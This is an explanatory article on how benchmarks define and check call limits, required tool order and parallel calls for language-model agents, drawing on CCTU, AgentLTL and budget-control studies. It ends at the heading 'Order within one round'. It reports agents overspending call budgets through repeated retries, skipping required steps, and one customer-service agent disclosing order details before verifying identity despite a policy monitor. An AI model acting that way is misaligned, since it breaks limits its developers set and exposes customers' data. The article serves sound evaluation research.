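# Call limits, ordering and simultaneous calls as constraints in benchmarks for tool-using language-model agents

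## Tool calls, rounds and traces

A tool-using agent is a language model that can act through other software as well as write text. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a flight search, a database query or a payment function, and the model's output determines which tool runs and with what inputs. Ye, Zhang and colleagues observed in *CCTU* (2026) that most evaluations of such agents look mainly at whether the model eventually answers the user's question. Their benchmark is one of a smaller group that also tests whether the agent follows stated rules along the way, such as calling a tool at most twice, calling one tool before another, or calling two tools together. Developers might use such rules to require that an agent get authorization before it reads certain data, or that it log a change at the moment it makes it.

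The same run can pass or fail one of these short rules depending on what "call", "before" or "together" means, so these terms need to be defined first.

### The agent loop

The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes tool use in *How tool use works* as a contract between the model and the developer's application. The cycle goes like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The description includes a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types.
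2. The model replies with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run one named tool with given arguments.
3. The application runs the tools and collects the results.
4. The application sends a new request that contains the conversation so far, the calls and the results.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a call. Normally that reply is the final answer.

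OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the same cycle with a user asking about the weather in Paris. The model returns a call to `get_weather` with Paris as the location. The application runs the function and sends the result, 25 degrees, to the model, which then answers the user. Each call has an identifier so that the application can match results to calls. The model receives the tool's schema and results but not its code.

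Some tools run on the provider's own servers instead. Anthropic's web search can run several searches within what the developer receives as a single response, which would complicate counting rounds. All the tools in CCTU run locally, so its checking program can inspect every call.

### Rounds, and several calls in one round

A round is one model output, containing either one or more tool calls or the final answer. Other authors call this a "turn" or "step". Ye and colleagues define a round in the agent's instructions as one cycle of processing an input and producing either a tool request or a final answer, with the count starting at 1. Under that definition the final answer uses up a round, so an agent with a budget of three rounds has two in which to call tools.

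In the simplest agents, each round contains exactly one call. *W&D* (2026), a paper on research agents, uses *Rₜ* for the model's reasoning at step *t* and *Aₜ* for its call. At the last step, *T*, the model produces an answer instead of a call. Parallel tool calling lets the model issue several calls in one step. This is useful because fewer steps mean less waiting and fewer tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage). Current models routinely make parallel calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that any response may contain several calls.

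Calls in the same round cannot use each other's results, because the model writes the arguments of every call in the round before the application returns any results. If the hotel search needs an arrival time that only the flight search can provide, the hotel search has to wait for the next round.

According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the interface prescribes no order for executing the calls, so the developer can run them simultaneously, one by one as listed, or in some mixture. Independent calls that only read data are usually safe to run simultaneously, while calls with side effects or ordering requirements may be better run in sequence. The application returns all the results together in the next message, one for each call, including an error result for any call it skipped, for example because an earlier call in the batch had failed. For Anthropic's computer and browser tools,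 however, the application must follow the listed order and stop at the first failure.

Calls "in the same round" are calls that the model issued together. They may have run at different times, and not necessarily in the order listed. In an earlier version of its page, Anthropic described the calls in one turn as unordered and said that Claude issues dependent calls in separate turns. It acknowledged that the model sometimes batches dependent calls, such as a request to create a record and another to update it. If the update fails because the record does not exist yet, the application returns the error and the model reissues the call.

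The one exception to the rule about results is the mode that OpenAI documents in *Programmatic Tool Calling*, in which a program makes the calls and can use earlier results to set the arguments of later calls. The definitions here assume that the model makes its calls directly.

### Traces and constraints

A trace is the ordered record of all tool calls in a run, with each call's arguments, result and round. Some authors call it a trajectory.

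Elkoussy and Perez (2026) give the most careful definition in *AgentLTL*, a formal language derived from temporal logic for writing rules about what an agent does and in what order. A program, rather than a language model, checks each rule against a trace and computes a compliance score between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted share of rules the trace satisfies.

Elkoussy and Perez write a call as a tuple cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i), where nᵢ is the tool's name, aᵢ its arguments, rᵢ the result and i the call's position in the run, counting from 0. A trace is the sequence τ = ⟨c₀, …, cₙ₋₁⟩. Position gives any two calls an order, even if the model issued both in the same round. The tuple doesn't record the round, but the log from which they build the trace stores a step number with each call. Both position and round matter, because calls that share a round number still have different positions.

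The evaluation uses only the recorded trace, without rerunning the agent. The verdict on a given trace therefore stays the same, even though models and tools may behave differently between runs.

A constraint is a stated rule about how the agent may act, separate from whether it solves the task. Elkoussy and Perez define it as a formula with no free variables, which every trace either satisfies or violates. A free variable is a placeholder whose value or range hasn't been specified. For example, "The agent reads file *x* before it edits file *x*" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the file or extends the rule to every file. Whoever writes the formula also settles any vagueness in the English sentence, deliberately or by accident.

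Developers can enforce some rules without relying on the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a setting that limits each response to at most one tool call. OpenAI also lets developers narrow the set of available tools, and recommends merging functions that always run one after the other. But these settings apply to one request at a time, and merging functions only helps when the sequence never varies. A rule that spans a whole run, such as "call this tool at most once", needs either extra code that counts calls or a model that follows the instruction in its prompt. Benchmarks of constrained tool use measure how well models follow such instructions.

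### Three separate questions about a run

An evaluator first checks whether the agent solved the task. This means comparing the final answer, or the state of the world after the run, with what the user wanted.

A well-formed call names a tool that exists, supplies every required argument and gives each argument the right type. A program can check each call separately using only the schema, and OpenAI's "strict mode" makes calls conform to the schema. A well-formed call can still return an error, for example if it searches for flights on a date last year.

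Checking whether the pattern of calls obeyed the stated rules requires the record of the whole run. Inspecting calls one at a time is not enough, because a second call to a tool may be identical to the first and still exceed the call limit.

An agent can reach the right answer while breaking a rule about its tool calls, or follow every rule and still get the answer wrong. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the first case with two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code base. In one run, the agent searches the files, opens the relevant one and then answers. In the other, it gives the same answer without looking anything up, presumably from memory of its training data. Both runs pass a check on the final answer, but only the first follows a rule that the agent must search before answering. Elkoussy and Perez argue that in some uses, skipping a required step is a failure even if the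 answer happens to be right, as when a medical triage agent skips a check for contraindications.

### From writing instructions to tool rules

Programmatic checks of whether models follow instructions began with instructions about writing. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 types of "verifiable instruction", such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. They wanted to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and model graders, which may be wrong. But a literal text match can also be wrong. For example, a model might put a required email postscript in bold and fail because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported both a strict and a loose score, and the share of instructions GPT-4 followed rose from 83.6% to 85.4% under the loose one. Qi, Peng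 and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, applied the approach to agents. They collected 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints each, and added a category of tool constraints, such as a ban on internet access or a restriction to certain functions. Ye and colleagues objected that such work mainly judges responses to a fixed instruction, whereas CCTU checks the agent after every output during the run.

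CCTU contains 200 test cases. Its constraints fall into 12 categories, which Ye and colleagues group into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the constraints govern |
|---|---|
| Resource | Number of rounds; total number of tool calls; number of calls to a specific tool |
| Behaviour | Order between tools; tools that must go together in one round; number of calls in one round |
| Toolset | Available tools and parameters; required parameters; parameter types |
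| Response | Length, format and content of the final answer |

In their own comparison of eight benchmarks, Ye and colleagues list CCTU as the only one with resource constraints. CCTU also counts well-formedness and answer format as constraints, so an agent can solve the task and follow the rules on the pattern of calls and still fail a case.

An average case combines seven constraint categories in a prompt of more than 4,700 tokens. In one published case, the agent must work out whether a monument is older than the telephone. It has to identify the monument from a chain of clues that starts with a philosopher famous for an allegory. The agent has at most 20 rounds. It may call `philosopher_concept_identifier` at most once, must call it before `historical_figure_info`, and must end its answer with a full stop. These rules are scattered under different headings of a long set of standing instructions,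 between paragraphs on planning and error handling.

### A running example

A smaller, invented case will serve for the rest of the discussion. An agent has to book a trip under three rules:

- Call `search_flights` at most once.
- Call `verify_user` before `book_trip`.
- Call `search_flights` and `search_hotels` together.

The run produces this trace, with the calls in each round in the order in which the model listed them:

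| Round | Model output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_flights` | Date error |
| 2 | `search_flights`, `search_hotels` | Both succeed |
| 3 | `verify_user`, `book_trip` | Both succeed |
| 4 | Final answer | None |

The agent made five calls in four rounds and booked the trip, so it solved the task. We also assume that every call was well formed, including the one in round 1, which had a correctly formatted date that the search could not use. The agent obeyed all three of its rules if each is read loosely, but broke all three if each is read strictly.

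## Limits on how often a tool may be called

The first rule in the trip example was to call `search_flights` at most once. This is a per-tool call limit. For a tool *t* with limit *m*, the number of calls to *t* in the trace must be at most *m*:

|{ i : nᵢ = *t* }| ≤ *m*

Here nᵢ is the name of the tool at position i, and the bars mean "the number of".

The formula counts calls regardless of their arguments, results, order or round. Two calls use up a limit of two whether the model issues them in the same round or ten rounds apart. The count never goes down, so an agent that exceeds the limit cannot bring the trace back within it. An agent that has not yet met a minimum can still do so at any point until the run ends.

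An agent usually has several tools and may have a limit on each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, write these limits as a list, b₁ to b_K, and require the agent to meet all of them on every question. A limit on total calls applies to the combined count for all tools. If calls have prices, the agent has to keep their total price within a budget, and a total call limit is the special case in which every call costs 1.

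AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, has a counting predicate, `CalledN`, which can express maximum, minimum and exact counts. An exact count is a maximum and a minimum with the same value, and a ban on a tool is a maximum of zero. In one of their tasks, the agent has to pass the even numbers in a list to `tool_b` and the odd ones to `tool_c`. The list contains no odd numbers, so the procedure forbids `tool_c`, and an agent that sends any number to it breaks the rule.

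### CCTU's three resource limits

CCTU limits three different quantities, and its software responds differently when an agent exceeds each one.

| Limit | What it counts | Possible bounds | If the agent exceeds the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction rounds | Model outputs, including the final answer | Minimum and maximum | The run ends |
| Tool call count | Calls to all tools together | Minimum and maximum | The software disregards further calls |
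| Specific tool call count | Calls to one named tool | Maximum only | That tool becomes unavailable; the others still work |

Reaching the limit on rounds has the most serious effect, because an agent that hasn't answered by then no longer can. An agent that uses up its calls to one tool may still find the information with another. Ye and colleagues wanted these constraints to discourage both too little tool use and too much trial and error, so the first two constraints can also have minimums.

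Making several calls at once can reduce the number of rounds an agent needs, but not the number of calls. The trip agent made five calls in four rounds. If it had called `verify_user` alongside the two searches in round 2, it would have made one call in round 3 instead of two, but still five in total.

### How CCTU counts calls to a tool

Ye and colleagues published the code that checks per-tool limits, a short Python class called `MaxCallsPerToolHandler`. It has two functions. `configure` reads the limits, and `check` examines each output from the model. Line by line, they work like this:

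1. `configure` loads a file that pairs the names of tools with their limits.
2. For each name in the file, it confirms that the test case has a tool with that name. If not, it stops with an error, which would catch a misspelt name.
3. It converts the limit to a whole number and stores it.
4. `check` returns immediately if the model's output is a final answer, since there are no calls to count.
5. Otherwise it goes through the calls in the order in which the model listed them. For each call, it reads the tool's name and adds one to that tool's counter.
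6. It then compares the counter with the limit. If the counter is higher, it attaches an error to that call, giving the name of the tool, the number of calls so far and the maximum.

CCTU checks each model output before it runs the tools, so the handler adds one to the counter before the call has a result. Every attempt therefore counts, including calls that later fail.

Calls over the limit count too. If a tool has a limit of one and the agent has already called it twice, the message after its next attempt will show three calls. This handler also doesn't restore a call that a different rule blocks, so an agent that calls a tool too early could use up its only permitted call without getting a result.

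If the model calls a once-only tool twice in one round, the handler accepts the first call in the list and attaches the error to the second. The order of the calls therefore determines which set of arguments the handler accepts, but it doesn't change the number of violations.

### Attempts or successes

A benchmark could count only successful calls towards the limit. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each agent has a budget of tool calls, which only successful calls reduce, by 1 each. A failed call still uses some of the agent's separate budget for the tokens it writes.

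The trip agent passes under one of these two ways of counting and fails under the other. It called `search_flights` in round 1, got a date error, and called the tool again in round 2.

| What counts | Calls counted | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, as in CCTU | 2 | 1 | Broken in round 2 |
| Successes, as in Li and colleagues' budget | 1 | 1 | Obeyed |

During the run, CCTU would also have made `search_flights` unavailable at the second attempt, so the agent would have had to book the trip without any flight results or give up.

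Whether a limit should count attempted or successful calls depends on its purpose. If a provider bills for every request, a failed search costs as much as a successful one, and the developer should count attempts. If the developer wants to prevent duplicate bookings, the number of completed bookings matters more. But an error doesn't prove that a call had no effect. A payment can go through just before the connection times out, in which case the agent receives an error even though the customer has been charged.

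If a limit counts only successful calls, the benchmark must also define "successful", because a search may run without error but return nothing or something irrelevant. Counting every attempt avoids this problem and makes the limit easier to check, but it also makes the limit stricter when tools are unreliable.

### Why limits are hard to obey

Ye and colleagues found that, among resource constraints, models most often broke limits on the number of tool calls. They suspect this comes from training, because a model rewarded for eventually completing a task can learn to keep trying things until something works and to largely ignore how many calls it has made.

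In CCTU's case about the monument and the telephone, the agent may call `philosopher_concept_identifier` at most once. But the general instructions tell it to analyse any error, adjust its plan and retry until the sub-task succeeds, and the user's question repeats this advice. The model can follow both the limit and the advice only if it treats the limit as an exception.

The first guess matters much more when an agent cannot retry. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which Kimi K2.5 had to find where Palestinians and Israeli police clashed on 5 April 2023. With extended reasoning turned off, the model searched for "Israel", got no results, then searched for "Palestine" and found the answer, the Al-Aqsa Mosque. With reasoning turned on, it tried more specific places, first Jerusalem and then the West Bank, and ran out of calls. These guesses were sensible, but the tool recognised only the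 broader names.

The model also has to keep track of how many calls it has made. The limit appears once, in a prompt of thousands of tokens, and each round adds more text after it. CCTU's handler reports the count only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Until then, the model has to count its earlier calls in the conversation, separately for each tool with a limit.

Finally, a call that looks worthwhile now may leave too little of the budget for later calls. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that researches stocks with a fixed budget for each company. Web search costs almost nothing but may need repeated attempts. Searching official filings costs more, and the results depend on how the agent words its query. A premium data service is accurate but could use up most of the budget in one call. The agent could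 fail by buying the premium data too early or by making too many cheap searches, even though each purchase seemed reasonable.

### How much slack a limit leaves

Allowing one spare call per tool can considerably raise an agent's chance of success. Suppose a task needs one successful call to each of three tools, and each call succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With a limit of one call per tool, the agent succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. With a limit of two, both calls to a given tool fail with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so the agent succeeds with probability 0.96³, or about 0.88. In general, with *k* tools, a limit of *m* calls to each and a success probability of *p* per call, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ)ᵏ.

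A limit on total calls leaves more room for error than a limit on each tool, because the agent can use its spare calls to retry whichever tool fails. The table compares the two kinds of limit on the same task.

| Limit | Most calls the agent can make | Chance that all three tools succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One call per tool | 3 | 0.51 |
| Four calls in total | 4 | 0.82 |
| Five calls in total | 5 | 0.94 |
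| Two calls per tool | 6 | 0.88 |
| Six calls in total | 6 | 0.98 |

With three tools, a limit of five calls in total is better than a limit of two per tool, even though the per-tool limit permits six. If one tool fails twice under the per-tool limit, the agent can't retry it with calls left over from the other tools.

These figures are only a guide, because real calls aren't independent. An error message may show the model what to fix, which makes the second attempt more likely to succeed, but a tool that is offline will fail every time. If only successful calls count, a limit of one per tool doesn't reduce the agent's chance of success, as long as it has enough rounds and tokens to keep trying.

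Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, measure this kind of slack as "headroom", the number of calls allowed divided by the number needed. A headroom of 1 leaves no room for an unnecessary call. Their benchmark has 145 tasks that use live Korean government services, such as company disclosures and transport data. Domain experts wrote a reference trajectory for each task, which determines the number of calls needed.

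The tasks need about five calls on average, and the mean headroom is 2.45, though headroom varies a lot by subject. District administration tasks need 5.41 calls on average and have a mean headroom of 1.55, while law tasks need 3.55 calls and have a mean headroom of 3.63. The subjects therefore differ in room for mistakes as well as in the difficulty of the questions.

In this benchmark, an agent that exceeds the call limit gets an efficiency score of 0, but its run still counts. Kim and colleagues calculate efficiency as the average of two fractions: the share of calls that aren't redundant duplicates, and the number of calls needed divided by the number made. For example, if a task needs five calls and an agent makes eight, one of them a duplicate, the fractions are 7/8 and 5/8, so its efficiency is 0.75. If the task allowed only seven calls, its efficiency would be 0. Efficiency makes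 up half of the agent's action score, and the other half is the share of reference calls it made correctly, so an agent that made every reference call correctly and then exceeded the limit would still get 0.5.

Headroom is accurate only if the estimate of how many calls the task needs is accurate. One CCTU case allowed a single call for a question that needed two, until the annotators raised the limit. Kim and colleagues' measure also covers only total calls, so two sets of limits can have the same headroom but differ considerably in difficulty. In the table above, "two calls per tool" and "six calls in total" both have a headroom of 2.

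### Telling the agent what remains

If models lose track of how many calls they have left, developers could tell them. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with agents that had two tools, one to search the web and one to read a page. Their "Budget Tracker", which requires no extra training of the model, first gives the agent advice on how to behave at different levels of remaining budget. After each tool response, it adds a short note with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool.

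With each tool limited to 100 calls, the tracker raised the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on all three sets of difficult research questions. The nine gains over agents without the tracker ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of them are about the size of the variation between runs, so their consistency is more convincing than any single result.

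The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, show what changed:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Average pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
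| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and cost 31% less. But when both had a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker made more calls than the ordinary agent and read almost twice as many pages. The ordinary agent's usual problem was stopping too early. Even with 100 searches available, it used about 14, either because it believed it had found the answer or because it was stuck.

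The models in this experiment, now more than a year old, made better use of a limited number of calls when they could see how many remained. The experiment doesn't measure whether models obey limits, because the software ended the run when either tool's budget ran out.

Li and colleagues go further and have the software choose which line of enquiry gets the next call. Their agent explores several lines at once, and the same model scores how promising each one is. The software then picks a line at random, with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the line's score and r is the fraction remaining of the call budget or the token budget, whichever is lower. If one line scores twice as high as its only rival, the software picks it two times in three when the full budget is available. When a quarter of the budget is left, the exponent is 4, so the weights are 16 to 1 and the software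 picks the higher-scoring line 94% of the time.

Li and colleagues compared their method with running independent attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. Across four sets of questions, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time when using the method with a budget of 5 calls. With independent attempts, it did so 19.4% of the time on 5 calls and 33.4% on 20. Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, at a budget of 10 calls. Exploring several lines without any scores did worse than independent attempts, at 21.5% against 26.8%. Adding scores raised the result to 30.9%, and adjusting the choice to the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%.

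### When calls have prices

Liu, Tian and colleagues tested whether models would stay within a budget when nothing forced them to. They took 765 tasks from the StableToolBench benchmark and offered the agent 20 relevant tools for each. Every tool had a random price between 5 and 50 per call, and the budget was 50, enough for ten calls to a tool priced at 5 but only one call to a tool priced above 25. Every call counted against the budget, even if it returned nothing useful, and a run that went over budget scored zero.

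| Model | Information about cost | Runs within budget | Average spending | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 34.5% | 102.1 | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Prices and spending so far | 67.2% | 43.4 | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | None | 24.7% | 145.8 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Prices and spending so far | 87.6% | 38.1 | 48.5% |

Feedback about costs helped a great deal, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on almost a third of tasks, even though its average spending was below the budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues attribute the overspending to repeated retries and unproductive exploration. Both models are small, and larger models might be better at keeping to a budget, but the result shows that a model can exceed its budget even when it can see a running total.

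The paper's method, INTENT, forecasts the cost of the rest of the task before it allows a call. A second model simulates how the agent would continue if every call achieved its purpose, which reveals the agent's current plan. INTENT then accounts for retries by dividing the price of each planned call by its estimated probability of success. If a call costs 20 and works half the time, it takes two attempts on average, so the expected cost is 40.

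Suppose the agent has 50 left and plans to follow this call with a reliable one that costs 15. The forecast is 55, so on its strictest settings INTENT would block the first call even though the agent can afford it. INTENT then shows the agent the planned calls and their chances of success so that the agent can look for a cheaper plan. Developers can make the check more lenient by multiplying the forecast by a number below 1. This may be sensible because the forecast is pessimistic in assuming that the agent learns nothing from a failed attempt.

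With INTENT, both models stayed within budget on every task, and the share of tasks solved rose to 63.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and 76.0% for GPT-5 nano. The higher solve rates are more impressive than the perfect compliance, which any software that blocks unaffordable calls can achieve. A simpler method that abandons any line of action once it would exceed the budget also never overspent, but it solved only 44.9% and 57.2% of tasks. The forecast helps because it stops the agent from making an affordable call that would leave it unable to finish the task. INTENT used 1.7 and 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent with no information about costs.

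### When the model must work out the budget

A single call limit can also cover many separate questions. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that could search the web for only some of the questions in a set. The model has to decide which questions a search would help most and how many searches to make within the limit.

Searching can improve some answers and make others worse. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 people, places and other things, once without a search tool and once with a compulsory search. Searching improved 44% of the 350 answers that had room for improvement, but worsened 32% of the 150 that were already highly accurate. In one example, a model correctly described sky blue as a colour. When it had search results about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it described the club instead, and its accuracy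 score fell from 1 to 0.58.

To test whether models stay within a budget, Wu and colleagues set a total of $10,000 and varied the price of a call. At $25 a call, for example, a model could afford to search for 400 of the 500 questions. When the prompt stated the budget, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still systematically overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B and another version of Qwen3-30B often exceeded it even when a call cost more than $50, and the Llama and Mistral models barely responded to the price. When the models had to work out the budget, none of them controlled their use of the tool.

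Wu and colleagues also looked at whether the models used their calls well. For a limit of *K* calls, they counted only the first *K* that a model made and compared the resulting improvement with that from the best possible choice of *K* questions. Some models could pick out the single question where a search would help most, but their choices matched the ideal ranking less closely as *K* grew. This scoring method puts a model at a disadvantage if it starts with easy questions, since it may use up its calls before it reaches the hard ones.

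A model's internal activations may indicate that it needs help even when its behaviour doesn't. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each open model's activations to predict which questions the model would answer poorly without a search, and gave the available searches to those questions first. When the models had to describe people, places and things and could search for only 40% of them, this raised the average score from 0.67 to 0.71 for Gemma3-27B and from 0.64 to 0.67 for Llama3.2-3B, compared with letting the models choose when to search. It made no difference for GPT-OSS-120B at that limit, and slightly lowered its score at a limit of 20%. Predicting whether a search would improve the answer proved much harder, because that also depends on what the search returns.

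## Required order between calls

An ordering constraint requires the agent to call one tool before another. In the trip example, the agent has to call `verify_user` before `book_trip`. This wording leaves open whether an agent that verifies the customer and then books nothing has obeyed the rule, and whether one verification is enough for two bookings. Rule languages differ on these questions, and in two of them the word "before" refers to different rules.

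### Four meanings of "A before B"

In the definitions below, first(A) is the position of the first call to tool A in the trace.

AgentLTL's predicate `Before(A, B)` holds if the agent calls both tools and the first A comes earlier than the first B:

first(A) < first(B)

Elkoussy and Perez count the comparison as false if the agent never calls one of the tools, so leaving out a call also counts as an ordering failure. For example, an agent that verifies a customer, finds no suitable flight and stops would fail `Before(verify_user, book_trip)`. This strictness makes sense when every step is compulsory. In their benchmark, a program works through each task to produce a correct trace and derives the rules from that trace, so the agent needs to make both calls.

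Precedence restricts only B. The agent may not call B until it has called A, but it doesn't have to call either:

the agent never calls B, or first(A) < first(B)

This is usually what a developer wants from an authorization rule, because an agent that books nothing can't have made an unauthorized booking.

Developers can write a longer procedure as a list of tools. AgentLTL's `InOrder` holds for a list t₁, …, t_k if the trace has positions i₁ < i₂ < … < i_k at which the agent called t₁, t₂ and so on. The agent may make other calls in between. A program can check this in one pass through the trace by looking for t₁, then looking for t₂ after that point, and so on. The trace passes if the program finds every tool on the list.

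The last meaning is that each B needs its own earlier A. The first B has to follow the first A, the second B has to follow the second A, and so on. This would suit a rule that every payment needs a separate approval. AgentLTL can express it with `InstanceBefore`, which compares one numbered call to A with one numbered call to B.

The table applies the four definitions to short traces.

| Rule | A | B, A | A, B, B | A, B, A, B |
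|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both called, first A before first B (`Before`) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No B until an A (precedence) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A and later B somewhere in the trace (`InOrder`) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Each B has its own earlier A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

`Before` and `InOrder` agree on all four traces but disagree on B, A, B. `Before` fails that trace because the first call is to B, and `InOrder` passes it because it contains an A followed by a B. An agent that booked a trip, verified the customer and then booked again would satisfy `InOrder`, so `InOrder` is a poor choice for an authorization rule.

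Another weakness of `Before` is that it ignores every call after the first to each tool. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's published runs, the agent gets a list of three numbers, calls `tool_b` on each and passes the three results to `tool_d`, which adds them up. The checking program reports that `tool_b` (call 2) came before `tool_d` (call 5). It would also have passed an agent that called `tool_d` after processing only one number. To rule that out, the developer must require the third call to `tool_b` to come before the first call to `tool_d`. `AllBefore`, which requires several tools to precede another, also checks only the first call to each.

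### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought to the study of computer programs in 1977, extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Ordering rules need four of these operators. In the table, *p* and *q* are statements that can be true at some positions in a trace and false at others.

| Operator | Meaning at a given position |
|---|---|
| G *p* ("globally") | *p* is true here and at every later position |
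| F *p* ("finally") | *p* is true here or at some later position |
| *p* U *q* ("until") | *q* is true here or later, and *p* is true at every position before that |
| *p* W *q* ("weak until") | Either *p* U *q*, or *p* is true from here to the end |

An agent's trace is finite, so "later" means before the end of the run. If A means "the call at this position is to tool A", and ¬ means "not", three of the definitions become:

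- `Before`: ((¬B) U A) and F B
- Precedence: (¬B) W A
- `InOrder` for two different tools: F(A and F B)

U and W differ only in that U requires A to happen. If the agent calls neither tool, (¬B) W A is true and (¬B) U A is false. *Finite-trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTLf)*, a documentation page for a small software project, describes a rule called `must_call_before` that uses W so that a run with neither call is not reported as a violation.

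If traces can be any length, no formula built from these operators can express the rule that each B needs its own earlier A. A checker would have to count how many more A's than B's have occurred, and that number has no upper bound. Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark can avoid the problem because the correct trace shows how many calls to compare.

The formulas also don't transfer directly to AgentLTL. Its predicate `Called(A)` is true if the agent calls A anywhere in the trace, not just at a particular position. If a developer wrote precedence as (¬`Called(B)`) W `Called(A)`, the trace B, A would wrongly pass, because `Called(A)` is already true at the start. A safer version is "not `Called(B)`, or `Before(A, B)`".

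Another common rule restricts what comes after a given call. Elkoussy and Perez give the example G(search → F cite), which means that the agent must cite at some point after every search. A precedence rule would instead allow the agent to search and never cite, but forbid it to cite without searching first. The English instruction "cite after you search" could mean either rule.

Ordering rules of this kind are older than language-model agents. Researchers who study business processes compare an organization's event logs with a model of how work should proceed. In 2007 Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and Wil van der Aalst introduced DECLARE, a language that lets a process designer state constraints instead of one fixed sequence of steps. For example, an insurer could require an assessment before any payment and let staff do everything else in any order. Elkoussy and Perez name DECLARE as a direct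 motivation for AgentLTL, which treats tool calls as the events and lets rules refer to the calls' arguments and results as well as their order.

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies temporal rules to systems of several cooperating agents. Developers can use these rules to check that a system still behaves correctly after they replace the underlying model. The wording of a model's output varies from run to run, so checking the sequence of actions is more robust than comparing texts.

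### Orders forced by data and orders imposed by policy

CCTU stores ordering rules as lists of tool names under the heading `order_constraints`. The rule in the trip example would look like this:

`{"order_constraints": [["verify_user", "book_trip"]]}`

A list can contain more than two tools, and a test case can have several lists. Ye and colleagues say these rules are often conditional. If the agent calls a tool too early, CCTU rejects the call and identifies the tools the agent must call first. The rule is closest to precedence, because CCTU rejects nothing if the agent never makes the later call.

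Ye and colleagues specify that the rules concern only the order of calls, and that the later tool need not use data from the earlier one. Such rules differ from data dependencies, where one call must come first because a later call needs its output.

Sometimes a call needs an earlier call's output as its argument. CCTU's case about the monument and the telephone contains a long chain of such calls. The agent identifies the philosopher as Plato, then finds his birthplace, Athens, and the movement that began there, democracy. Later calls lead to Benjamin Franklin, Pennsylvania, the Liberty Bell and finally the date 1752. An agent that skips a call won't have the argument for the next one, unless it guesses or already knows the answer.

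The same case shows that data usually determine only part of the order. The agent also has to look up the date of the telephone, 1876, and this lookup depends on nothing else, so it could come first. The agent uses `historical_information_retriever` for both dates. If a developer added the rule "`monument_locator` before `historical_information_retriever`" based on the chain, an agent that started with the telephone would break the rule even though it had all the information it needed. This is because the rule applies to every call to the tool, while only the call for the other date depends on the result of `monument_locator`.

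In other cases, only an instruction prevents the agent from making calls in the wrong order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. A customer called Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and gives her order number. The lookup tool requires only the order number, so it works whether or not the agent has confirmed who she is. In one run, the agent looked up the order immediately and disclosed the details, even though a second language model was checking its behaviour against the policy.

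A forum thread about the agent-building framework LangGraph, *Best Practices for Enforcing Tool Call Order in LangGraph?*, has a similar example. An agent may enrol a user in a plan only after it has listed the available plans and the user has seen the details of the chosen one. The enrolment tool would work without these steps, so the reply recommends putting a check inside the tool that blocks enrolment until they are complete.

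A policy can also require a stricter order than the data do, even in a task with many data dependencies. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's tasks, the agent calls `tool_a` to find out how many times to call `tool_b`, makes those calls, and then repeats the process for the next number. If `tool_a` returns 2 each time, the correct sequence for two numbers is a, b, b, a, b, b. An agent could make both `tool_a` calls first and still have the information it needed, but the resulting sequence, a, a, b, b, b, b, fails `InOrder` because no `tool_a` call comes after a `tool_b` call. One layer of the benchmark's rules requires the full sequence of tool names from the correct trace, so this agent would lose points for a change that didn't affect the answer.

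That is fair if the evaluator wants to measure whether the agent follows instructions, since the prompt sets out a procedure and the agent didn't follow it. But a low score on such a rule is weaker evidence of danger than a low score on a rule about authorization.

### Order within one round

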